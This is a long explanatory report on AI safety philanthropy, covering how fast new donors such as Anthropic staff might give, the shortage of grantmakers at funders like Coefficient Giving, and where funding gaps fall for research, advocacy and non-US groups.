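Moskovitz and Tuna created Good Ventures in 2011, a year before Facebook went public, and began funding AI safety in 2015. They spent some of the intervening time researching which causes to support, and AI safety was so small in 2011 that there was little to fund. Both causes of delay are smaller for a donor starting in 2026. Good Ventures kept funding AI safety, and its money was still the largest source of grants in the field 11 years after it started doing so. The couple also invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally.

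The FTX Future Fund was much faster. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and his foundation opened the fund in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund made its first grants within months, partly by giving outside experts their own budgets to distribute. It had announced that it could in principle give up to $1 billion that year, and by September it had committed about $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, before some grantees had received their money, and others later faced demands to return theirs.

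Anthropic's donors are unlikely to repeat that disaster. Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud, while Anthropic sells a real product and its staff earned their shares legitimately. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts from Anthropic staff even if the whole AI industry collapsed. But a fall in the share price could still wipe out money charities were expecting. A charity that had hired people because of a pledge would then have to find other funding for their salaries.

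The OpenAI Foundation started with an enormous endowment and many staff to hire. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the business. A year later, it had still not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

The foundation has promised to give $1 billion within a year, which is less than half a per cent of its $220 billion stake. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. It would then have to pay out 5% a year, or $11 billion across all its causes at the stake's current value. Reich noted that the foundation could legally meet its $1 billion promise by putting money into donor-advised funds, though Berger doubted it would.

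### How long new donors take

The table measures the donor response lag from when each donor had money or an organisation for giving it away. The delays would be much longer if counted from when donors first became rich on paper. Anthropic's founders, for example, will have waited more than six years after starting the company before they can sell most of their shares.

| Donor | Starting point | AI safety grants | Delay |
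|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | Foundation created in 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| FTX Future Fund | Fund opened in February 2022 | Spring 2022 | A few months |
| OpenAI Foundation | Stake received in October 2025 | Being finalised in June 2026 | At least 8 months |

The table leaves out the roughly $2 million that OpenAI's nonprofit gave to AI safety in 2024, before it had the stake. Three donors are too few to give a reliable average, but the delay for a new donor is likely to be between a few months and four years.

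Most of Anthropic's new donors will probably take one to three years after their lockup ends to make grants. People who still have full-time jobs would struggle to match the few months that the Future Fund needed, but four years is probably too long for people who already know about AI safety and can hire an adviser. If employees put their shares into donor-advised funds in May 2027 and then paid out at the average rate, half the money would still be in the funds in summer 2030. On that basis, most of the Anthropic money that reaches AI safety this decade will arrive between 2028 and 2030.

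Donors can shorten the delay by funding an existing adviser instead of building a staff, as long as the adviser has enough grantmakers to handle the money. They can also let outside experts make some of the decisions, as the Future Fund did. Reich suggests that donors who use a donor-advised fund commit to paying out 10% or 20% a year. People who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have a strong reason to spend before then. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that he expects this urgency to make AI donors give faster, although he finds that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

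Donors can use the lockup to prepare. An employee who chooses an adviser and agrees on a first set of grants over the winter could pay researchers within weeks of the lockup ending, while one who starts looking for an adviser in May 2027 may not make a grant until 2028.

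## Why money waits for grantmakers

A donor who has sold shares and chosen AI safety as a cause still needs a grantmaker to turn the money into research. In early 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world did that job for AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it has more money than its staff can give away well. Critics doubt that a shortage of staff is the real obstacle, because they can name organisations that would take more money.

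### From a donor's decision to a payment

Grantmakers first have to find a project. Those interviewed by 80,000 Hours look for leads at conferences, read new research, and ask promising people what they would do with a million dollars. They also publish requests for proposals, and a single request can bring in 500 projects. If nobody proposes a project they think the field needs, they can design it themselves and recruit a founder.

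Next, the grantmaker assesses the plan and the people. AI safety grantmakers do fewer cost-effectiveness calculations than those in global health, and rely more on judgement, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants. Applicants have a reason to oversell their plans, so the grantmaker also talks to independent experts and to people who have worked with the applicant. In an example 80,000 Hours blended from several real cases, an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get on with their new team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to fund them and, if so, how to monitor them.

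The grantmaker then sets terms, such as paying for only part of the plan or promising more money if the team meets milestones, and writes a recommendation for whoever approves the grant. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, points out that a grant can look obvious to a specialist but not to a busy chief executive. Part of the job is therefore arguing for good projects inside the organisation.

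After paying out a grant, the grantmaker checks on progress, gives advice, helps find staff or board members, and eventually decides whether to renew. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on work other than making grants, such as writing strategy memos and hiring.

A slow funding decision can prevent a project from starting. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, described two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to found an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if her team had moved more slowly.

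### Answering applications and creating organisations

Passive grantmakers respond to applications and renewal requests, while active grantmakers start with a gap in the field and create an organisation to fill it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (Muehlhauser, 2025) describes three steps in active grantmaking: scope the project, headhunt a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The founder usually reshapes the plan around their own strengths.

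Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar than renewing grants. In a made-up example, a renewal takes 40 hours, starting a new organisation takes 400, and each moves $2 million. A grantmaker working 1,600 hours a year could move $80 million through 40 renewals or $8 million through four new organisations.

In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) recalls a researcher who asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant. The researcher and a colleague later founded Theorem, which works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. They told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

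Coefficient Giving has moved towards active grantmaking because it receives no good applications for many of the projects it wants. It closed a request for proposals on AI governance to free up staff for this work, though Muehlhauser would have preferred enough people for both. The staff shortage therefore comes partly from a decision to spend more staff time on each dollar it grants.

### How much money each grantmaker moves

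In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers investigate and recommend grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and similar staff are included. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it, but nobody seems to have published a better one.

In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money usually sat in an account for another year. In its notice for the same hiring round, Coefficient Giving gave a lower figure, an average of at least $10 million a year per grantmaker, but said many moved far more. The notice also covered biosecurity, where it gives much less.

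Dividing the money by the number of grantmakers gives a rough check. The table uses Mendel's figures for his team, Manifund's estimates for Coefficient Giving and for the field's total funding, and Hazell's count of grantmakers.

| Group | Money | Grantmakers | Money per grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, 2025 | Over $140M | 3 | About $47M |
| Coefficient Giving, all AI safety, 2026 | $1,000M | About 30 | About $33M |
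| Whole field, 2025 | $570M | 30–60 | $10M–19M |
| Whole field, 2026 | $1,850M | 30–60 | $31M–62M |

Muehlhauser's $30 million is therefore realistic for Coefficient Giving. It is too high for many junior grantmakers elsewhere, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

Mendel's team provides the best evidence that a shortage of staff limits spending. Its headcount tripled in about a year, the amount it granted roughly tripled too, and the team judged that the quality of its grants did not fall. If a shortage of good projects had been the limit, the new staff would have had to share the same grants or accept worse ones. But Coefficient Giving was also expanding its AI safety budget in 2025, which could explain both the hiring and the extra grants.

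Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough being rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. 80,000 Hours heard similar accounts from other major funders, but Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Hazell and most of the others who describe the problem work in grantmaking and were encouraging people to join, so they have a reason to make the job sound important. Coefficient Giving's closing of a request for proposals is more persuasive evidence, because it meant losing applications the funder would have liked to receive.

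Grantmaking teams have grown, though mostly more slowly than the money. Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 between early 2025 and January 2026. At Coefficient Giving, the number of staff working on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years, according to Hazell's quick comparison of staff lists. The later growth equals 26% to 36% a year, far slower than the recent growth in the organisation's AI safety commitments.

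### A formula for deployed money

A simple formula shows when more grantmakers would help:

Deployed money = the smaller of (available money) and (grantmakers × dollars per grantmaker)

Fifty grantmakers can move $1.5 billion a year at $30 million each, or $5 billion at $100 million each. The table compares these capacities with the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, and with an invented figure of $6 billion for a later year in which Anthropic's founders and staff are giving.

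| Available money | Dollars per grantmaker | Capacity of 50 grantmakers | Deployed | Left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.85B | $30M | $1.5B | $1.5B | $0.35B |
| $1.85B | $100M | $5B | $1.85B | None |
| $6B | $30M | $1.5B | $1.5B | $4.5B |
| $6B | $100M | $5B | $5B | $1B |

If each grantmaker could give away $30 million, the field would need 62 of them to give away $1.85 billion and 200 to give away $6 billion. If each could give away $100 million, 19 would be enough to give away the full $1.85 billion, and hiring more would not increase that amount.

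The formula treats dollars per grantmaker as fixed, but funders can change that figure. By the estimates above, it roughly tripled across the field between 2025 and 2026, mainly because funders made larger grants. One $160 million grant to an organisation such as Resolution moves as much money as 80 grants of $2 million. The formula also leaves out the supply of good projects. If few proposals clear the funding bar, an extra grantmaker adds only the projects they can find or create.

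### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, questioned Muehlhauser's argument in the comments on the post on 17 May 2026. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even on Coefficient Giving's own worldview: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, a centre for AI journalism. He stressed that the list was a quick illustration. But if an outsider could name $50 million of worthwhile grants in one sentence, it was hard to see why money should go unspent for lack of staff.

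Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes worked as a recommender. The fund hires people from the community for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might still lack money:

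- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to investigate.

The last two reasons are shortages of staff time, but the funding bar is not. If Coefficient Giving would rather keep $10 million than fund an organisation that could do some good with it, it needs a better project, and a new grantmaker would help only by finding or creating one. More staff at Coefficient Giving also wouldn't help a grantee that wants to depend on it less. Muehlhauser's reasons could explain Alexander's observation, but he didn't say how often each applied, so we can't tell how much of the unspent money is due to understaffing.

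Established organisations did have room for much more money, as Alexander thought, and faster grant investigations probably helped to release it, as Muehlhauser's account of a queue would predict. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had shortened its investigations and cut steps from its approval process. It had recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and most of the grants over $20 million it had ever made for catastrophic risks were from 2026.

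Muehlhauser replied that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders respond to applications, whereas his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. He also said that Coefficient Giving sometimes had private information that made it doubt the fund's choices.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's record suggests that part-time recommenders can be very productive at passive grantmaking. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 12 recommenders and $34.3 million of recommended grants, or $2.9 million per recommender. If they worked full time for the one or two months Alexander described, they each moved $17 million to $34 million per year of work, about the same as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. These figures don't count the fund's staff of about seven, who run the process.

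But the recommenders suggested much smaller sums than Alexander had in mind: $1.13 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS. More than half of the $2.75 million total was conditional on other donors giving as well. Someone who can tell that METR deserves half a million dollars may not know whether it could use $10 million well.

The process isn't especially fast for applicants either. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) set a deadline of 22 April for its main round and expected to announce recommendations in September. Alexander's own grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because it couldn't assess them deeply enough, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

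Alexander's comparison therefore works well for renewals and applications from established groups, and poorly for new organisations. Muehlhauser never explained why Coefficient Giving couldn't use part-time recommenders to clear its own queue, which would free full-time staff to look for founders.

### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Another commenter doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. With about 1,400 AI safety workers and 50 grantmakers, there is one grantmaker for every 28 workers. At about 10 people per organisation, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grant, and renewals for well-known groups should take little effort.

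A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that the better comparison is with the number of people who could work on AI safety if they had funding. Renewals also take time when grantmakers help with strategy and key hires. One of her colleagues, for instance, had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security. The commenter was not persuaded, objecting that nearly everyone might count as someone who could work on AI safety, and that if good projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run one.

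The ratio is different when measured in money. If a worker costs $250,000 a year, 28 workers cost $7 million, while a grantmaker who moves $30 million could pay for 120. Most of the money therefore has to go towards expansion, new organisations or costs such as computing. This answers the objection that grantmakers have too little to do, but the case for hiring more of them then depends on whether they can create good organisations.

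A third commenter made this point and asked for evidence that active grantmaking works. The public evidence is limited. Coefficient Giving can point to successes such as Theorem, but it chose the examples itself, and Hazell says that many of the best are too sensitive to describe. Nobody in the discussion said how many attempts had failed.

### Why funders leave posts empty

Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for a hiring round with at least 10 posts because it lacked applicants, yet it received more than 1,500 applications in total. It often hires fewer people in a round than it planned. When Mendel received his offer, he was the only candidate left. Commenters asked why the organisation didn't hire the runner-up, or hire more managers if managers' time was the problem.

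Muehlhauser answered that a weaker hire would take up scarce management time, and that he had other reasons he didn't list. Mendel expected his team to lower its hiring bar slightly but feared that lowering it a lot would do gradual, long-term damage. He accepted that the team might have the balance wrong. Hazell thinks Coefficient Giving has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

An empty post delays $30 million in grants rather than losing the money, which weakens the critics' case for lowering the hiring bar. If a year's delay reduces the value of a grant by a fifth, an empty post costs the equivalent of $6 million a year. A weaker grantmaker who moved the full $30 million on time, but chose projects worth a fifth less, would cost just as much and would also need managing. Lowering the bar makes sense if the best rejected candidates are only slightly worse than the people Coefficient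 Giving hires, but outsiders can't tell whether they are. The case for lowering it gets stronger as people expect transformative AI sooner, because delay then reduces the value of grants more.

### Ways to move money faster

Coefficient Giving has already tried the simplest remedy, investigating grants less. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The organisation committed more to AI safety in August 2026 than in all of 2024, but much of that is due to larger grants, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the lighter checks saved.

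Lighter checks also make mistakes more likely. One commenter thought the organisation's 2017 grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. 80,000 Hours warns that a project may still be looking for money because other funders found something wrong with it. Quick decisions are safest for renewals, where the funder has already seen the team at work. They help less with small grants, because legal and administrative costs depend mainly on the number of grants, not their size.

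Regranting gives outside experts their own budgets. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that it is easier to find such people, and give more money to those who choose well, than to build a large professional staff. Regranting can also involve researchers who don't want to leave their jobs. Manifund (2025) describes budgets of at least $100,000 for each regrantor and grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which can reach a recipient's bank account in under a week.

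Regrantors move little money, however. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who moves $30 million a year gives away that much in about two months. Regranting is better suited to finding unknown people early. In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund calculates that its 2023 grants to Timaeus, a research group that has since merged into Resolution, have repaid its whole regranting budget. Manifund attributes a fifth of Resolution's $160 million grant to Timaeus and treats money raised as a measure of impact. The result is therefore better evidence of regrantors' ability to spot groups that large funders will later support than of the research's success.

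The funding platform Lightcone Commons combines part-time evaluators with more frequent rounds. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) planned to distribute about $20 million in the first round and to hold another every three months. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to start and 20 to 30 hours for each later round, and receive 2% of the money they direct. At 50 hours each, the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round could in theory have distributed the money in 350 hours, at a rate of about $57,000 an hour. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in 1,600 hours distributes about $19,000 an hour. However, many evaluators will work longer than the minimum, and the 350 hours exclude the first screening and the paperwork, which the platform's staff do.

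More frequent rounds mostly shorten the wait. Under the published timetable, applicants wait two to five months for a decision, depending on when they apply. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the wait to two or three weeks. Some invited grantors can also pay out within a week or two and reclaim the money if the next round supports the same project. Faster decisions help people who have to choose between a grant and a job. But the total given away in a year stays the same unless evaluators spend less time on each application or more of them take part.

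Funders can save evaluators' time by asking for short applications first. Britain's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 for a full application, and announced 60 grantees.

None of this creates the organisations that nobody has proposed. Kim (2026) argues in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that funders ask too much of applicants, who have to work out what the field lacks, design a project and be the right person to run it. Kim would divide these jobs among different people. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for shorter ideas, then helps find someone to lead the work. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ full-time strategists to look for neglected problems and plan projects to solve them.

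Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders through a public call, talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals, so the search depends less on grantmakers' own contacts. This could save time, because a scout who knows many engineers doesn't also have to be good at assessing budgets. But the jobs are hard to separate completely. A commenter with experience of incubating organisations warned that it is hard to pass on a vision, or to find a talented person who isn't already doing something equally useful. The people best able to lead a new research organisation are often senior researchers whom existing teams can't spare.

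## How large the funding gap is, and which projects it falls on

The size of the AI safety funding gap depends on how good a project must be to deserve funding. Applicants ask for far more than any funder thinks is worth paying, while the best-known technical groups can now raise tens of millions of dollars. Projects are most likely to be underfunded if the largest donors can't or won't support them, as with political campaigns, or if they need money from local or independent sources.

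### One list of projects, many gaps

Suppose applicants for ten projects request $40 million in total, and funders have $10 million. The funders score each project by how much good they expect each dollar to do, and fund the highest-scoring projects first. The last column shows, for each project, what the funding gap would be if its score were the minimum for funding.

| Project | Request | Good per dollar | Gap at this bar |
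|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4M | 10 | None |
| B | $3M | 8 | None |
| C | $3M | 6 | None |
| D | $2M | 5 | $2M |
| E | $5M | 4 | $7M |
| F | $3M | 3 | $10M |
| G | $4M | 2 | $14M |
| H | $6M | 1.5 | $20M |
| I | $5M | 1 | $25M |
| J | $5M | 0.5 | $30M |

At a bar of 6 there is no gap, because the funders' $10 million covers A, B and C. At a bar of 3 the gap is $10 million, and if every request counts it is $30 million. Doubling the funders' money would close the gap at a bar of 3 but leave $20 million of requests unmet.

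Funders set their bar by comparing a grant with other uses of the money. Coefficient Giving tries to equalise returns within causes and sometimes across them, so that the last dollar it spends on AI safety does about as much good as the last dollar it spends elsewhere. Its bar therefore sits roughly where its budget runs out, and the funding gap above that bar should be close to zero. If good projects above the bar still go unfunded, the cause is something other than the size of the budget, perhaps a shortage of grantmakers or a rule against funding that kind of group.

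### Demand in open calls

The funding gap in Britain's Alignment Project looks much larger when measured against all applications than against the shortlist. The project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. The 101 shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before outside experts and a board made the final choice.

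The fund had £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. If the 740 unsuccessful applicants wanted the same amount on average, the gap was about £330 million. For only the 41 who were shortlisted but not funded, it was about £18 million. The lower figure is closer to a real funding gap because those applicants had passed a serious first assessment, though the reviewers may have rejected some on merit.

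The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project launched with just over £15 million, and new backers almost doubled that before the awards. The institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds are more informative, because its evaluators state what they would do with more money. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn, as the donor, draws similar curves for how far to defer to each evaluator. Software combines both sets of curves into a set of grants.

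Tallinn expected to give between $5 million and $15 million in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) puts the final total at $19.9 million. Evaluators recommended $19 million of that, and the rest came from advances to some groups that exceeded what the evaluators later recommended.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund then used the same curves to simulate larger budgets. According to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), 25 projects would have shared most of an extra $5 million, and 54 most of an extra $10 million. The largest additions included $640,000 for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and $440,000 for MATS.

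Tallinn gave 76% more in 2025, and the list of unfunded opportunities didn't get shorter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates how evaluators would have spent another $15 million, including $1.2 million for METR and $950,000 for SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The simulation divides up whatever budget the fund enters, so it shows where additional money would go but doesn't prove that those grants would meet another funder's standards. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and one of the 2024 evaluators, warned that they had put less thought into these extra grants than into the real ones.

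Coefficient Giving put out a call for technical research proposals in 2025. The launch post, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, described it as partly an experiment to find out how much funding researchers wanted. Applicants in 21 research areas could start with a 300-word summary. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million over five months, or much more if the proposals were good enough.

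The call helped Coefficient Giving raise its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. This is the best evidence of a large funding gap among projects that meet a demanding standard, because the funder reviewed the proposals and paid for them. Coefficient Giving thinks better AI models had made safety experiments more useful, so some of these projects may not have been worth funding a year earlier. It has not said how many people applied, so the success rate is unknown.

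Funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting applications. One grantmaker said that most of the applications they rejected were for projects that would do too little good even if they went well. More money in the field would help these projects only if funders lowered their standards. In a minority of cases, the grantmaker lacked evidence that the applicant could carry out the plan, and those applicants might succeed after building a track record.

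The person who ran the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained that funders apply no written scoring criteria to most governance grants. They sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders, whose corrections didn't change this point. The author also never learned how many meetings or changes to legislation a donor expected for $2 million. The author depended on these funders and so had a stake in the argument. Scoring is also hard when nobody can observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe. But without a stated reason, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the project fell short of the funder's standard, belonged to an excluded category, or just reached a busy grantmaker.

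### Gaps inside a growing total

In December 2024, Todd described several kinds of AI safety work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Todd guessed that groups doing the excluded work could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that the bar in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round was 1.5 to 3 times higher for them than Good Ventures' bar. At the upper end, an excluded project that did twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' weakest grants would still get nothing.

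A growing field doesn't automatically help these groups. Suppose the main donor, which won't fund them, gives $75 million and other donors give $25 million. If the main donor doubles its giving, total funding rises from $100 million to $175 million, but the excluded groups still have only $25 million to compete for. If their number has grown with the rest of the field, there is less money for each group.

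The money outside Coefficient Giving has probably grown too. On Manifund's November list it was about $160 million in 2025, or 28% of the total, which is close to Todd's guess for the previous year. The forecasts for 2026 imply $850 million, or 46%. Without the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants nobody can yet trace, the figure is still $600 million. Some of this money came from Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving, and the other funders have restrictions of their own, so excluded groups can't compete for all of it.

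Some of the exclusions on Todd's list have also weakened or disappeared.

| Work that Good Ventures did not fund, or not fully, in 2024 | Latest position |
|---|---|
| Technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI | Now receive very large grants |
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Some still outside its scope in October 2025 |
| Digital sentience (whether AI systems could have feelings) | Longview and Macroscopic have programmes |
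| The rationalist community, including the forum LessWrong | Moskovitz helps pay for Lightcone Commons |
| Think tanks outside the United States | Astralis supports work in Europe and Asia |
| Outreach to school pupils | One group could still use more money in 2025 |
| Political campaigns | Still barred by law |

The change is clearest in technical research. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was underfunding nonprofits like FAR.AI, partly because it had trouble hiring grantmakers. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the grant record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $383,000 for the group the year before.

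The rationalist community's funding position has changed less than the table might suggest. Lightcone Commons comes from the same organisation as LessWrong, but Moskovitz's money is for the platform to pass on to other projects, so it isn't evidence that Good Ventures will fund LessWrong itself again.

Other gaps come from disagreements about what works. In the comments on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a critic who had spoken to Coefficient Giving three times concluded that it could fund work on what some researchers see as the hardest parts of alignment, but mostly doesn't. The critic thought few of its grantmakers had the technical background to judge that work. Coefficient Giving's staff could answer that the proposals don't meet their standards. A larger budget for Coefficient Giving might not close this gap, but a second funder with different expertise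 could settle the disagreement by funding some of the work.

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares AI safety funding to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, though it acknowledges that the field has several other funders. One way around the problem is for the largest funder to advise other donors. Open Philanthropy told applicants to its governance call that strong proposals might be funded by Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other donors. A group can therefore reach many donors with one application. But the same staff choose which proposals those donors see, so a project they misjudge may get no money from any of them.

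### Are outside donors' grants two to five times as good?

Coefficient Giving reported in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it could usually offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Marginal grants are those that only just qualify for funding, so this doesn't mean that outside donors' grants would be more cost-effective than Good Ventures' typical grant.

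Part of the case for other donors is that Good Ventures declines some excellent projects. Some policy groups also need donors who suit their politics or their country, and independent donors can make bets that Coefficient Giving overlooks. For example, Coefficient Giving was slow to expand its technical research funding, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some of this research.

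Coefficient Giving also argued that the whole field is underfunded, since philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to fighting climate change. That is a reason to give to AI safety, but it can't explain the multiple, because a general shortage of money makes Good Ventures' last dollar more valuable too.

Many leading groups want to get only a minority of their money from any one source, which can leave a gap that Good Ventures is willing but unable to fill. Suppose a group needs $10 million, will take at most half its income from Good Ventures, and has raised $3 million elsewhere. It can accept only $3 million from Good Ventures, which leaves it $4 million short. Each extra dollar from another donor would let Good Ventures add a dollar.

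This match is worth less than it seems, because Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else. Say that a marginal Good Ventures grant does 1 unit of good per dollar, and the group does *v* units. The outside dollar and the matching dollar together do 2*v* units, but the field loses the 1 unit that Good Ventures' dollar would have done elsewhere. The outside donor's real effect is therefore:

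Good per outside dollar = 2*v* − 1

If the group is only as good as a marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the match adds nothing. With a full match, Todd's range of 1.5 to 3 for *v* becomes a multiple of 2 to 5. The fit with the estimate from Coefficient Giving, which gave no calculation, may be a coincidence, because Todd was also describing groups that Good Ventures mostly wouldn't fund. Without a match, the multiple is just *v*. Still, the two estimates are compatible, and matching could explain why Coefficient Giving's is higher.

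Coefficient Giving had an incentive to report a high number. It was looking for more large donors to advise, and its partnerships team grew from 2 people to 10 around this time. But it also admitted that its main donor's marginal grants were worse than those others could make, and it recommended two funds it doesn't control. The direction of the claim is credible, but the size is uncertain.

It also predates the 2026 expansion. Outside donors' advantage would have grown if Good Ventures lowered its bar to spend more, and shrunk if new donors entered the neglected areas. According to Muehlhauser, other donors' money was still scarcer than Good Ventures' money in May 2026.

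### Political advocacy

American tax law divides political work among several kinds of organisation. An ordinary charity, called a 501(c)(3) after a section of the tax code, can do a limited amount of lobbying but can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby freely and can support candidates, provided this isn't its main activity, which in practice means spending less than half its money on it. A super PAC can spend as much as it likes on election advertising but has to name its donors.

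Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to 501(c)(4) groups or super PACs. For someone whose deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, giving $1 million to a research charity costs $650,000, while giving it to a campaign costs the full $1 million. The campaign would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be as good a use of the donor's money.

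Money that is already in a foundation or a donor-advised fund is even harder to use for political work. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and faces tight limits on supporting lobbying. Donor-advised funds can't pay for campaigns either, so AI company staff who put their shares into one before choosing a cause can no longer spend that money on elections.

Even gifts to political groups can come with limits. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), but forbade its use in federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April. Newspapers had assumed the money would help elect candidates who favour AI safeguards. By April the super PACs linked to Public First Action had disclosed $3.5 million of spending, while Leading the Future, which backs candidates who want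 weaker regulation, had raised more than $50 million.

Individuals have supplied some of the missing election money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that six people had given directly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000. At least $5.5 million more came from undisclosed donors through Public First Action. In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei. These sums are small compared with the hundreds of millions going to research and with the other side's election fund.

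That comparison alone doesn't prove a shortage, because advocacy may need less money than research. The former head of the Center for AI Policy estimated that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and argued that many good proposals have nobody to turn them into bills and lobby for them. They suspected that grantmakers, most of whom have academic backgrounds, are more comfortable funding research. The former head's own experience running an advocacy group may have influenced these views.

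The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators provide some independent evidence that advocacy is short of money. Their largest recommendation in 2024 was $1.6 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Todd thought it could use more. A year later, the evaluators would have given it $840,000 of an extra $15 million, more than all but two other groups. So people who could fund both research and advocacy saw unusually good uses for money in advocacy. Tax rules also make this shortage likely to last, since most of the field's new money is charitable.

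### Groups outside the United States and Britain

A think tank in Paris or Canberra may lose influence if officials see it as a project of American billionaires. Todd said that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear to be influenced by an American funder. Coefficient Giving also said that groups working on European policy benefit from donors who are identifiably European. More money from California does little for these groups, and they may be unable to use it.

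The 2024 evaluations suggest that some of these groups were shorter of money than their British counterparts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.08 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and $364,000 for the Simon Institute, which Todd named as a leading European group. With an extra $10 million to distribute, the fund would have recommended about a third more for the Centre and more than twice as much for the Simon Institute. This compares only two organisations, and the evaluators may simply have thought that the Simon Institute had more room to grow.

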